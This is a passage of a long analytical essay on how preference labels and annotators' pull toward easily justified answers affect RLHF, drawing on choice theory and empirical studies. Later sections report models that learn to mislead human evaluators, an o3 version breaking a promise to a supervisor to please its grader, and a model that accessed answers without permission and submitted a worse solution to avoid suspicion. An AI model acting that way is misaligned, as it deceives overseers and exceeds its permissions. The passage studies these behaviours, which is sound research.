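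To learn her preference, an observer needs evidence beyond her choices. If the observer knows she could have defended an answer she rejected, the rejection shows that she preferred the answer she chose. Cherepanov and colleagues show that knowing she could not have defended an answer doesn't help, since she might have liked it or disliked it.

A developer could also change what counts as a reason. Suppose the developer starts to accept "seems more likely to be accurate" as a reason, and the annotator then switches from the long answer to the plain one. She could already defend the long answer, so her switch shows that she prefers the plain one. This inference works with only two answers, as long as the new rule changes what she can defend but not what she believes the developer wants.

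Snyder and colleagues used a related idea in a 1979 experiment. When two screens showed the same film, people tended to watch with a person in a wheelchair instead of alone. When the films differed, they tended to watch alone, perhaps because they could tell themselves they preferred the other film. Cherepanov and colleagues warn that even a full cycle of such choices doesn't prove that anyone wanted to avoid the person in the wheelchair. That conclusion also requires assuming that people could always have justified sitting with that person. Inferences about annotators who lack an excuse would need similar assumptions.

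The theory omits some of the reasons that Shafir and colleagues had in mind. In it, adding options can make a choice harder to defend but never easier. Yet reasons such as "it clearly beats that one" and "it's the one in the middle" become available only when another option is added. Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone is embarrassed to take the most comfortable chair, and can justify taking the second most comfortable only while the best one is there.

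The theory also assumes that a person always makes the same choice from the same set. Annotators don't, so one reversal could be a slip, and a researcher would need many repeated choices to establish the pattern. The theory also recovers only the annotator's preference, which is evidence of quality only if her hunches are good.

### Which properties count

A choice can depend on more than the menu of options. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe each option by its properties. In any situation, only some properties motivate the person, and she picks the option whose motivating properties she likes best. Context can change which properties motivate her, as when different wordings of a question draw attention to different things. She can also care about a property that depends on the context itself, such as whether an option follows a local norm.

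Both could happen in annotation. The annotator in the wing example might care mainly about which explanation seems right when there is no comment box. If one is added, she might start to care about numbered steps, or she might want a choice that follows the guidelines. Her choice could then change even if her underlying ranking of bundles of properties stayed the same.

This theory can explain a change in choice between the same two answers, so it suits preference labels better than a theory based only on menus. An observer would need to see the same pairs judged in different contexts and to describe the answers by the right properties. The observer could then predict choices in untried contexts, because familiar properties recur in new combinations. But the theory doesn't determine which context's choices reflect quality. If the annotator notices numbered steps only when she has to write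 a comment, the developer still has to decide whether the comment box distracted her or made her judge more carefully.

### Bargaining between criteria

In Cherepanov and colleagues' model, the annotator has a preference separate from her reasons. De Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in a paper also called *Reason-based choice*, remove that preference and treat a choice as a bargain between two inner "selves", each of which ranks the options by one criterion. Each option gets a score on each criterion, equal to the number of available options it beats. The person picks the option whose lower score is highest.

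In the earlier example, the plain answer comes second on both completeness and formatting. It beats one rival on each criterion, so its scores are 1 and 1. The long answer scores 2 on completeness and 0 on formatting, and the tidy one scores 0 and 2. The plain answer wins because its lower score is 1, while the lower score of each rival is 0. When only two of the answers are compared, each wins on one criterion and loses on the other, so the rule predicts a tie.

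The same three answers gave the opposite pattern in the rationalization example, where the plain answer beat each of the others in a pair but lost when all three were present. An experiment with such answers could therefore test whether annotators look for an option that is best on some accepted criterion or one that is acceptable on all of them.

The bargaining rule also produces the attraction effect. The long and tidy answers tie when they are the only options. Suppose a fourth text is then added that is less complete and worse formatted than the long answer, but more complete than the tidy one. The long answer now scores 2 on completeness and 1 on formatting, while the tidy one still scores 0 on completeness, so the long answer wins.

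The rule produces both effects for any options, which is hard to reconcile with Frederick and colleagues' finding that the attraction effect occurred with numbers but not with verbal descriptions. The predicted ties are also a problem, because a rule that gives both criteria equal power can't produce the prominence effect that Slovic found.

De Clippel and Eliaz show that a person's choices from sets of different sizes, with ties recorded, can reveal how the person ranks the relevant options on each criterion, but not which ranking belongs to which criterion. The choices reveal nothing about overall quality, because in this model the person has no overall view of the options.

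### Learning context effects from data

The models described so far start from a theory of how people use reasons. Statisticians and computer scientists instead use large sets of choices to estimate how options affect each other, without assuming why they do.

Seshadri and colleagues give each ordered pair of options a number, u(x, z), for how much the presence of z raises or lowers the value of x. The value of x in a set is the sum of these numbers for all the other options in the set, and choice probabilities follow from the values much as in the Bradley–Terry model. With 100 options, the model has 9,899 free parameters, compared with 99 for Bradley–Terry. A version with fewer parameters gives each option two short lists of numbers, one for how it responds to other options and one for how it affects them.

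With only two answers, the formula becomes

P(x over y) = s(u(x, y) - u(y, x))

where s is the logistic function. The labels can determine the difference but not the two numbers, so an observer can't tell whether y makes x look better or x makes y look worse. Seshadri and colleagues prove that the model can't be pinned down by choices from sets of any single size. Three options chosen 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, for example, are consistent with any result at all when the same options meet in pairs. The data have to include sets of at least two sizes. Choices from every set of two different sizes are enough, unless the two sizes are pairs and the complete list.

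In tests on 5,029 commuting trips and 3,157 shopping trips in the San Francisco area, the model predicted new choices better than the standard model, and a statistical test strongly rejected the assumption that the other options don't matter. The model also predicted well which of three nature photographs people would pick as the odd one out. The other two pictures obviously matter in that task, so this result shows that the method can detect context effects but doesn't show that they are common.

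Models that fit separate parameters for each option are of little use for annotation, because nearly every prompt brings new answers. *DeepHalo*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes options by their features, so it can apply what it learns to options it hasn't seen. It splits each option's value into a base value, the effect of each other option, the effect of each pair of other options, and so on. Researchers can choose how many of these levels the network includes.

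In an invented drinks market, most people who want a cola choose Pepsi over Coke. The network correctly learned from simulated purchases that Coke is less attractive relative to 7-Up and Sprite when Pepsi is available.

DeepHalo's advantage on real data was modest. In a set of 275,609 hotel bookings with up to 38 hotels to choose from, the standard model gave the booked hotel an average probability of 7.2% (geometric mean). The best neural network without context effects gave it 7.6%, and DeepHalo gave it 8.0%. So roughly half of the improvement came from a more flexible description of the hotels themselves.

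With only pairs of answers to compare, DeepHalo has the same problem as the earlier model. It can't separate an answer's base value from its rival's effect on it, because the two always appear together. Larger sets of answers separate these, but not quality from justifiability, because an advantage that holds against every rival counts as part of the answer's own value, as in the Bradley–Terry model. These models can remove only the part of justifiability that depends on which answers appear together.

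### Averaging ranks across attributes

A result from October 2026 shows that the way a model combines reasons matters a lot. The model in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) gives each attribute an attention weight between 0 and 1. An option earns points on each attribute for its rank among the options present, with one point for last place, two for second to last, and so on. Its chance of being chosen is the attention-weighted average of its points across attributes, divided by the total points available on one attribute. Any remaining probability is the chance of choosing nothing.

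In the earlier example of the long and tidy answers, if attention is 0.6 to completeness and 0.9 to formatting, 40% of annotators choose the tidy answer, 35% choose the long one, and 25% choose nothing. Suppose a third answer, the decoy, is worse than the long answer on both attributes but more complete than the tidy one. With the decoy added, 30% choose the long answer and 27.5% the tidy one, because the decoy raises the long answer's rank on both attributes but the tidy answer's rank only on formatting. The decoy reverses the order whenever attention to completeness is between 50% and 100% of attention to formatting.

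Basu Mallik and colleagues call this reversal the attraction effect, but it is weaker than the effect Simonson and Tversky reported, in which the better pen's share rose. The long answer's share falls from 35% to 30%, and it takes the lead only because the tidy answer loses more. Under this formula, an option's share cannot rise when a third option joins a pair. Even the top rank on an attribute drops from two of three points in a pair to three of six among three options.

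This rule can't produce the compromise effect. When one option ranks second on both attributes and each of its two rivals ranks first on one and last on the other, the middle option's probability of being chosen is the average of its rivals' probabilities, so it can't be higher than both. De Clippel and Eliaz's rule also uses ranks, but it uses an option's worst rank instead of averaging, so the middle option wins.

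Unlike the other models, this one lets a researcher infer a person's ranking on each attribute from pairs, if the person judges one attribute at a time. To infer the attention weights, the researcher also needs to know how often people accept a single option, described by one attribute, instead of choosing nothing. Nvidia's separate ratings for correctness, coherence and other qualities would approximate these rankings, but the annotator can see the whole answer, so a good layout may have influenced her rating for correctness.

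### What preference labels would have to include

In a standard preference dataset, each prompt appears once, with two answers, under one set of instructions. A developer would have to show some of the same answers in both pairs and threes to use the menu-based models, and vary the context to use Dietrich and List's theory.

Existing rankings of four or five answers could supply the missing data if annotators choose their first answer from the full set, their second from the remaining answers, and so on. Each ranking would then give choices from sets of several sizes. This also requires annotators to ignore the answers they have already placed, which they may not do because those answers are usually still on the screen.

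Zhang and colleagues mention the alignment of language models as one reason to study choice, but the real choices they analyse are about hotels and travel. Seshadri and colleagues used trips and photographs, and the other models in this section are mainly theoretical. The models' success elsewhere is weak evidence about annotators, because annotators compare long texts instead of a short list of prices and journey times.

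### Whether a flexible model can be wrong

Shafir and colleagues worry that reasons can be found for any choice. Formal models raise the same worry, because a model with enough rationales or parameters may fit any choices and therefore explain none of them. The worry is justified for small sets, since Cherepanov and colleagues show that their theory, with an ordinary preference order, can fit every possible pattern of choices among three options. The theory therefore helps to interpret the annotator's choices in the example with three answers, but those choices can't test it.

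Choices among four options can contradict the theory. If someone picks x over y in a pair, and picks x again from a set of four that includes y, the theory rules out her picking y from a subset of three that contains both. Under the theory, the three choices together would imply that she prefers x to y and also y to x.

*Categorize and randomize* (Sudano, 2025) models people as first picking a category and then an option within it. Choices within a category can follow any pattern, including the attraction and compromise effects, but adding an option to a category that is already present can't change the chance of choosing anything outside it. If annotators treated refusals as a category, a second refusal could shift choices among the refusals but not the share who pick a particular full answer, which a developer could check directly.

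Two results favour starting with a small number of context effects. Seshadri and colleagues simulated choices among six options that followed the standard model exactly. A test that compared the standard model with a fully flexible alternative wrongly rejected it far too often unless the sample was large. A test that used their own, more limited model as the alternative wrongly rejected it slightly less than 5% of the time, as it should. Zhang and colleagues found that, for the shopping trips, a model that allowed for the effects of one or two other options at a time fit the choices almost as well as one that allowed for every possible combination.

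## What happens when a model is trained on these labels

Most developers who use preference labels still fit one score per answer. If annotators respond to an answer's justifiability (j) as well as its quality (q), that score is q + g × j, where g is the weight on justifiability. Whether training on such scores improves the answers depends on g and on whether the model's better answers also tend to be easier to justify.

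### Picking the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to use the scores is to draw n answers to a prompt and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose that q and j are jointly normal across the answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is c. Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. On average, the winner's quality exceeds that of a random answer by

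m × (1 + gc)/√(1 + g² + 2gc)

Here 1 + gc is the covariance between quality and score, and the square root is the standard deviation of the scores. The formula for justifiability is the same, except that g + c replaces 1 + gc. With 16 answers, m is about 1.77.

| g | c | Change in quality | Change in justifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.77 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | +1.38 | +1.10 |
| 0.8 | -0.6 | +1.11 | +0.43 |
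| 2 | 0 | +0.79 | +1.58 |
| 2 | -0.6 | -0.22 | +1.53 |

If g is 0.8, as in the wing example, and quality and justifiability are uncorrelated, selection still delivers 78% of the improvement that unbiased labels would give. It also makes the answers much easier to justify, which the developer didn't intend.

Quality falls only if 1 + gc is negative. Since c can't go below -1, g must be above 1, which means annotators give justifiability more weight than quality. The better answers must also be clearly harder to defend. If g is 2, for example, c must be below -0.5. Nobody has measured g or c for annotators, so the table shows only what could happen.

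In this model, drawing more answers makes the effect larger but doesn't change its direction. With 64 answers, the loss in the bottom row grows from 0.22 to 0.29.

Reinforcement learning follows the same rule. Shapira and colleagues prove that training raises a trait when its covariance with exp(β × score) is positive. β is larger when the developer penalises drift from the original model less. If quality (q) and justifiability (j) are jointly normal and training reaches its optimum, quality changes by β(1 + gc) and justifiability by β(g + c).

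Real scores may not be normally distributed, in which case the direction of the effect can depend on how hard the developer optimises. The average score of answers with the trait matters under light optimisation, but a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate under heavy optimisation. So a developer who sees quality improve in a light test can't assume that it will keep improving with heavier optimisation.

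Shapira and colleagues also show that the amplification is small when the original model almost always gives the same kind of answer. If the model agrees with a user's false belief 1% of the time, there are far fewer agreeing answers for training to reinforce than if it agrees half the time.

### When better answers are harder to defend

The correlation c describes the answers one model gives to one prompt. It is probably positive for a weak model, because some of its answers are off topic or unfinished, which makes them both bad and hard to defend. A better model produces fewer of these, so more of the remaining differences in quality come from errors that an annotator can't see, and c should move towards zero.

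The correlation between being easy to justify and being correct turns negative when a correct answer lacks something the annotator could have cited as a reason to choose it. For example, the true explanation of a wing's lift is harder to break into three firm steps than the false one. The honest answer to an unsolved question is "nobody knows", which lacks the date and mechanism that an invented answer can include. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than the ordinary ones but got the lowest ratings. A model that can't find the right answer to a hard question can also still write a good defence of a wrong one.

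Expert annotators, like the engineer judging the wing answers, push c the other way.

A developer who looks only at average quality could miss the prompts where c is negative. Suppose g is 2 and c is -0.6 on a fifth of prompts, while g is 0.8 and c is 0 on the rest. Average quality then rises by 1.06, even though the answers to the first group get worse.

Selection also changes the correlation between quality and justifiability among the winning answers. If two answers have the same score, the one with higher quality must be less justifiable. When g is 0.8 and c starts at zero, the winners of many 16-answer contests have a correlation of about -0.5. So justifiability may be unrelated to quality in the model's raw answers but a mild sign of lower quality in the ones that reach users. A second round of selection on the same score would still raise quality, because higher scores still go with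 better answers. A second round would lower quality only if the new annotators' g were above about 1.7.

### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected people's ability to spot its errors. They used two models with 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs.

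For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of answers and arguments for this task and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how annotators judge them. In a pilot, annotators had mostly written simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

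Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to 250 questions, and ten students who knew Python judged programs written for 250 programming problems. The outputs came from before and after training, and the judges did not know which model had written each one. The readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

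| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Annotators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its figures don't reflect a change in how often the model was right.

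The annotators tried as hard as before, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the wrong programs now tended to pass those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's. Yet it passed every test the annotator wrote, while the original model's program failed the first one.

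The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Yet approving them became easier to justify, since passing all of an annotator's tests is a good reason to approve a program the annotator can't follow. In the question-answering task, one annotator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

These annotators earned more for correct judgements, so most of them probably believed the answers they approved. The result is therefore evidence about people misjudging quality, and only indirectly about people choosing an answer they suspect is wrong.

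Wen and colleagues checked how closely the two-test reward matched human judgement. Its correlation with annotators' ratings was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two annotators (0.63). True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the ratings, so by this measure the flawed reward predicted annotators' ratings better than correctness did.

The researchers also trained models with rewards for true correctness and had people judge outputs on 160 of the tasks. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted grew much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that those rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the question-answering model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, so it often left annotators unsure.

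### What the critics found

The reward for programs was a stand-in for human feedback, and the question-answering experiment had a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found in the code that the software had cut each passage from an average of about 5,000 tokens to its first few hundred during training. When they had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% didn't contain enough information to answer the questions, and the reward models weren't given the passages at all.

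In the selection formula, the model had almost no way to raise q and the reward models could not detect it, so training could only raise j. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the original setup, the model ended up answering with the same letter about 98% of the time, and its arguments kept earning higher rewards.

Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could fit them, and let it reason before answering. With the arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So most of the improvement came from the full passages, and some of the original problem came from other details of the setup.

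According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often have limited information too. That is a fair point about judges, but the paper doesn't mention it, and the reply doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should lack the passage.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, test the task-specific reward with full passages, or retrain the model that wrote programs, so their critique leaves some questions open. About a third of the programming prompts were cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, so the rise from 31.3% to 45.7% is probably larger than ordinary training would produce. Chandna and colleagues still think the underlying risk is plausible.

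The most useful reading is that training makes answers more persuasive when it can't make them better. This can happen without a bug, whenever a question is too hard for the model and the annotator can't tell whether the answer is right.

### Later evidence, and models that track the grader

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares models before and after training on human feedback. Evaluators gave a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80% of the trained model's answers, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording, and statements that were literally true but misleading. The rise in vague wording suggests that assertiveness isn't the only style that pleases evaluators.

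In all the work so far, training makes a model produce more of some feature that judges like, such as numbered steps. A model could instead learn to work out what its grader prefers and produce that, but its answers would look the same as if it had just learned the feature until the grader changed.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

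In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

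The 87% was close to how often the late version broke its promise before it saw any documents. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents described the leadership as wanting the task finished.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's preference gained influence during training relative to users' preferences, leadership's preferences and EU law. The relative influence of those three changed comparatively little. The grader's gain was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

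The study used a program that scored code as its grader and didn't involve annotators. It shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's general tendency to follow the grader, which would be harder to correct than a fixed preference for bold text. A model with this tendency might give engineers accurate physics and everyone else three tidy steps. Penalising the tidy steps would only teach it that this particular grader gives them lower scores.

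Newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader lowered its reward. They also cite a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. The model chose the more defensible answer over the better one, though it did so to hide a breach rather than to decide between answers of similar quality.

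### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

Wu's choice-blindness study found that annotators rarely noticed swapped answers, and Wu also tested how much wrong labels harm reward models. Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF, trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 untouched pairs.

Wu measured the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Wu estimates that 16.3% of labels had to be flipped to halve that gap in a model with 86 million parameters, and 32.6% in one with 2 billion. Commercial reward models are often larger and may need more flipped labels for the same effect. These flips are in addition to errors already in the data, which Wu puts at 10–15%.

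Little of the damage was visible in accuracy. For the smaller model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. If 88% of annotators prefer A to B, the formula implies a score gap of about 2. Reversing a random 20% of the labels lowers A's share to 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 73%, which halves the gap to about 1 but leaves A ahead. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer scores higher, so it barely changes until the share of reversed labels approaches 50%.

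As the labels got noisier, the reward model relied more on answer length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Labeling errors unrelated to length can therefore strengthen a reward model's bias toward long answers.

Label errors do much more damage when they fall on pairs with close scores. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. In the smaller model, reversing the close pairs changed which answer scored higher in 40% of test pairs, and reversing the clear pairs changed it in 23%. Reversing half of all labels at random changed it in 44%.

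Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. In Bradley–Terry training, each pair changes the model in proportion to the probability the model gives to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.5 when the model scores both answers equally but only 0.12 once it correctly scores one answer 2 points higher, so it soon learns little from clear pairs. This explanation is incomplete, because a clear pair with a reversed label pushes the model in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.88. The finding is better supported than the explanation, and it is still worrying here because people are most likely to choose by justifiability when pairs are close.

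Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the winners with the undamaged model. With half the labels reversed, picking the top answer was no better than picking at random. The damaged model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. But the undamaged model was trained on labels from the same annotators, so this test couldn't reveal any habit those annotators shared.

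### Random flips and a systematic pull

Randomly flipping labels is only a rough substitute for annotators who favour defensible answers. It shrinks every gap between answers towards zero but leaves the better answer ahead, whereas favouring defensible answers can put the worse one ahead.

Suppose the scores contain random noise with a variance of 0.64 instead of a bias towards justifiability. By the selection formula, picking the best of 16 answers then raises quality by 1.38, the same gain as when g is 0.8 and c is zero. So if justifiability is unrelated to quality, a developer who measures only quality can't tell the bias from noise.

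When c is negative, a strong enough pull can make quality worse, whereas noise can at most reduce the gain in quality to zero. Wu's figures of 16% and 33% therefore aren't safe limits for systematic errors. A smaller share of wrong labels could do more harm if they all favoured the same kind of answer, and reversing every close pair is closer to that case than reversing labels at random.

### Training answers to be easy to check

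If people approve wrong answers because they can't check them, a developer could train the model to write answers that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems.

OpenAI's *Prover verifier games improve legibility* first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Annotators had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones. Here, rewarding correctness made good answers harder to follow, which is one way c can turn negative.

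Their alternative was a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. It earns a reward for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. The verifier then trains on solutions from both roles, using the known correct answers, and the next round begins.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. Annotators also judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, although no human took part in the training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those produced before any training, and they were correct much more often.

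The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained on correctness alone, a drop in accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They thought the tax might be avoidable, because they had used the same text as both the model's working and its explanation. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, separate the two by training one model only to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer.

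The sneaky solutions also changed during training, from ones with several obvious mistakes to mostly sound ones with one small error, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. Annotators caught fewer of them as training went on, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot study had design flaws. The game therefore also produces a model that is good at writing convincing errors, which is useful for training verifiers but risky for other purposes.

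A further experiment removed the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is close to training on justifiability alone. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. Retraining the verifier on the results generally made it harder to exploit, but another flawed pilot found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions.

The two kinds of training treat wrong answers differently. A wrong answer can be easy to defend, but Kirchner and colleagues count solutions as checkable only if the verifier accepts correct ones and rejects wrong ones written to fool it. Training for this requires knowing which answers are wrong. That was easy for school mathematics, but developers rely on preference labels mostly where nobody has an answer key.

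The confident, wrong answer about aeroplane wings is easy to defend and also fairly easy to check, because its false second step is a definite claim that an annotator can look up. If she doesn't look it up, that clear step becomes her reason for choosing the answer.

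## How to detect the pull and reduce it

Labels alone can't separate quality from justifiability, so a researcher has to vary both how easy an answer is to defend and whether the annotator must defend her choice. Simonson varied both with beers and cars, but the studies of model answers have varied at most one.

### Crossing wording with the need to justify

The experiment needs pairs of answers whose quality is judged independently of the annotators. For the wing question, engineers would check every claim and confirm that the hedged answer, A, is better than the confident one, B. A stays the same, while B comes in two versions that make identical claims, one in ordinary paragraphs and the other in three firm steps. Half the annotators only choose an answer, while the other half know they must also write a reason for a reviewer to read. Each annotator sees only one version of B, so there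 are four groups.

Suppose that when annotators don't have to give a reason, B wins 40% of the time when it is written in paragraphs and 50% when it is written in steps. Any of the four explanations for the appeal of such features could account for this 10-point gap, but they predict different results when annotators have to justify their choices.

| Why steps help B | Gap with no reason required | Gap with a reason required | What else should happen |
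|---|---|---|---|
| People value the steps themselves | 10 points | 10 points | People still prefer the steps after learning that both versions make the same claims |
| Confidence is a cue to the truth | 10 points | 10 points | The gap shrinks when annotators can see checked facts |
| Fluent text feels better | 10 points | 10 points | Smoother sentences help B as much as numbered steps do |
| Steps are easy to defend | 10 points | More, say 20 | Steps gain more than smooth sentences, which are hard to cite as a reason |

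A wider gap would not be conclusive by itself, because writing a reason may draw attention to whatever is easy to put into words, as Wilson and Schooler argued. A researcher could add groups who write reasons that nobody will read. If the gap widens just as much in these groups, the cause is writing the reasons, not expecting a reviewer to read them.

The gap could also stay the same even if the pull exists. Having to give a reason makes some people check the facts, which would help A and could cancel out the pull towards the steps. The researcher should therefore record how long annotators spend and what they look up.

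The most useful addition would be to ask annotators, after they choose, which answer is more accurate, and to pay them a bonus if they are right. Suppose that requiring a reason makes them choose the easier-to-justify answer more often. If they don't also rate it as more accurate more often, some of them are choosing an answer they don't believe is the more accurate one. If they had misjudged its accuracy, their ratings would shift along with their choices.

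The experiment needs about 760 independent judgements in each group, or roughly 3,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that widens from 10 to 20 points. At the 30 cents a pair that annotators earned in the mouse-tracking study, that would cost about $900, plus extra pay for writing reasons. Detecting a widening of only 5 points would take four times as many judgements.

Earlier studies supply parts of this design. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people compared answers that differed in structure, jargon, length or flattery. But the instructions required every participant to give a detailed justification for their work to be accepted, so there was no group that chose without giving one. Requiring a reason is also realistic. Annotators for Nvidia's later dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), wrote justifications of one or two sentences, averaging 215 characters.

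Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the wording half of the design on AI judges. They took answers that passed automatic checks for following three formatting instructions and rewrote them to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering. Four open models then judged which version followed the instructions better. The correct verdict was a tie, which the models were allowed to declare, but they did so only 2–7% of the time. When the models scored each version separately from 1 to 7, they gave both the same score 85–93% of the time. So AI judges can break ties on tone even when told to assess something else. No one has tested whether people do the same, or whether requiring a reason makes them do it more.

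### Cheaper tests

A developer who can't run the full experiment can build small checks into ordinary annotation, such as repeating some pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a job that costs $5,000.

To test whether annotators favour answers that are easy to defend, a developer could have them compare the same answers twice and show a comment box for explaining their choice only one of those times. The developer could vary whether the box appears the first or second time. Repeating the comparison without the box would only measure how often people change their minds. With the box, random changes of mind should cancel out, whereas a pull towards defensible answers would give those answers more votes when the box is shown.

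Another easy check is to ask some annotators which answer to discard instead of which to keep. If the share who keep B and the share who discard it don't add up to 100%, the label depends on which question was asked. But replications of the custody problem went in both directions, and mistakes alone can produce a mismatch, so a mismatch may signal the pull but doesn't establish it.

Some annotators could also rate each answer separately. In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers from real conversations and rewrote the one that a judge had liked less. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored the answers one at a time. If annotators showed the same pattern, comparing the answers would be causing part of the pull.

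People's judgements depend on the format. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared annotators' scores for two answers seen side by side with scores for the same answers seen alone. The two formats gave different results about which answer was better in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of these differences may be ties in one format and narrow wins in the other, and the figure doesn't show which format is more accurate.

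Separate ratings have a weakness too, because people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both compare and rate 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more when comparing (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when rating (0.697), partly for that reason. But a habit the experts shared would also raise agreement, so the higher figure doesn't prove that comparisons measure quality better.

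The best inexpensive test is to let half the annotators declare a tie and make the other half choose. The developer looks at the pairs that most of the first half called equal. If the forced choices on those pairs split evenly, forcing adds only noise. If 80% of them go to the firmer answer, annotators share a way of breaking ties. That habit may come from the guidelines rather than from a search for reasons, but the developer at least learns how large its effect is. Tied pairs should be plentiful when the answers come from similar models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% in Chatbot Arena for models with nearly even records against each other.

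### What consistency checks catch

Ghafouri and colleagues make the fullest case for testing annotators before trusting their labels. They argue that a genuine preference should hold when the same person judges the same thing on another day, with different wording or in a different order, and should be consistent with that person's judgements of similar items.

Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing. On prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points, although there were only three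 pairs of such prompts.

The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm judgement on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

The 13.19 points are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. If each half supplied a similar number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

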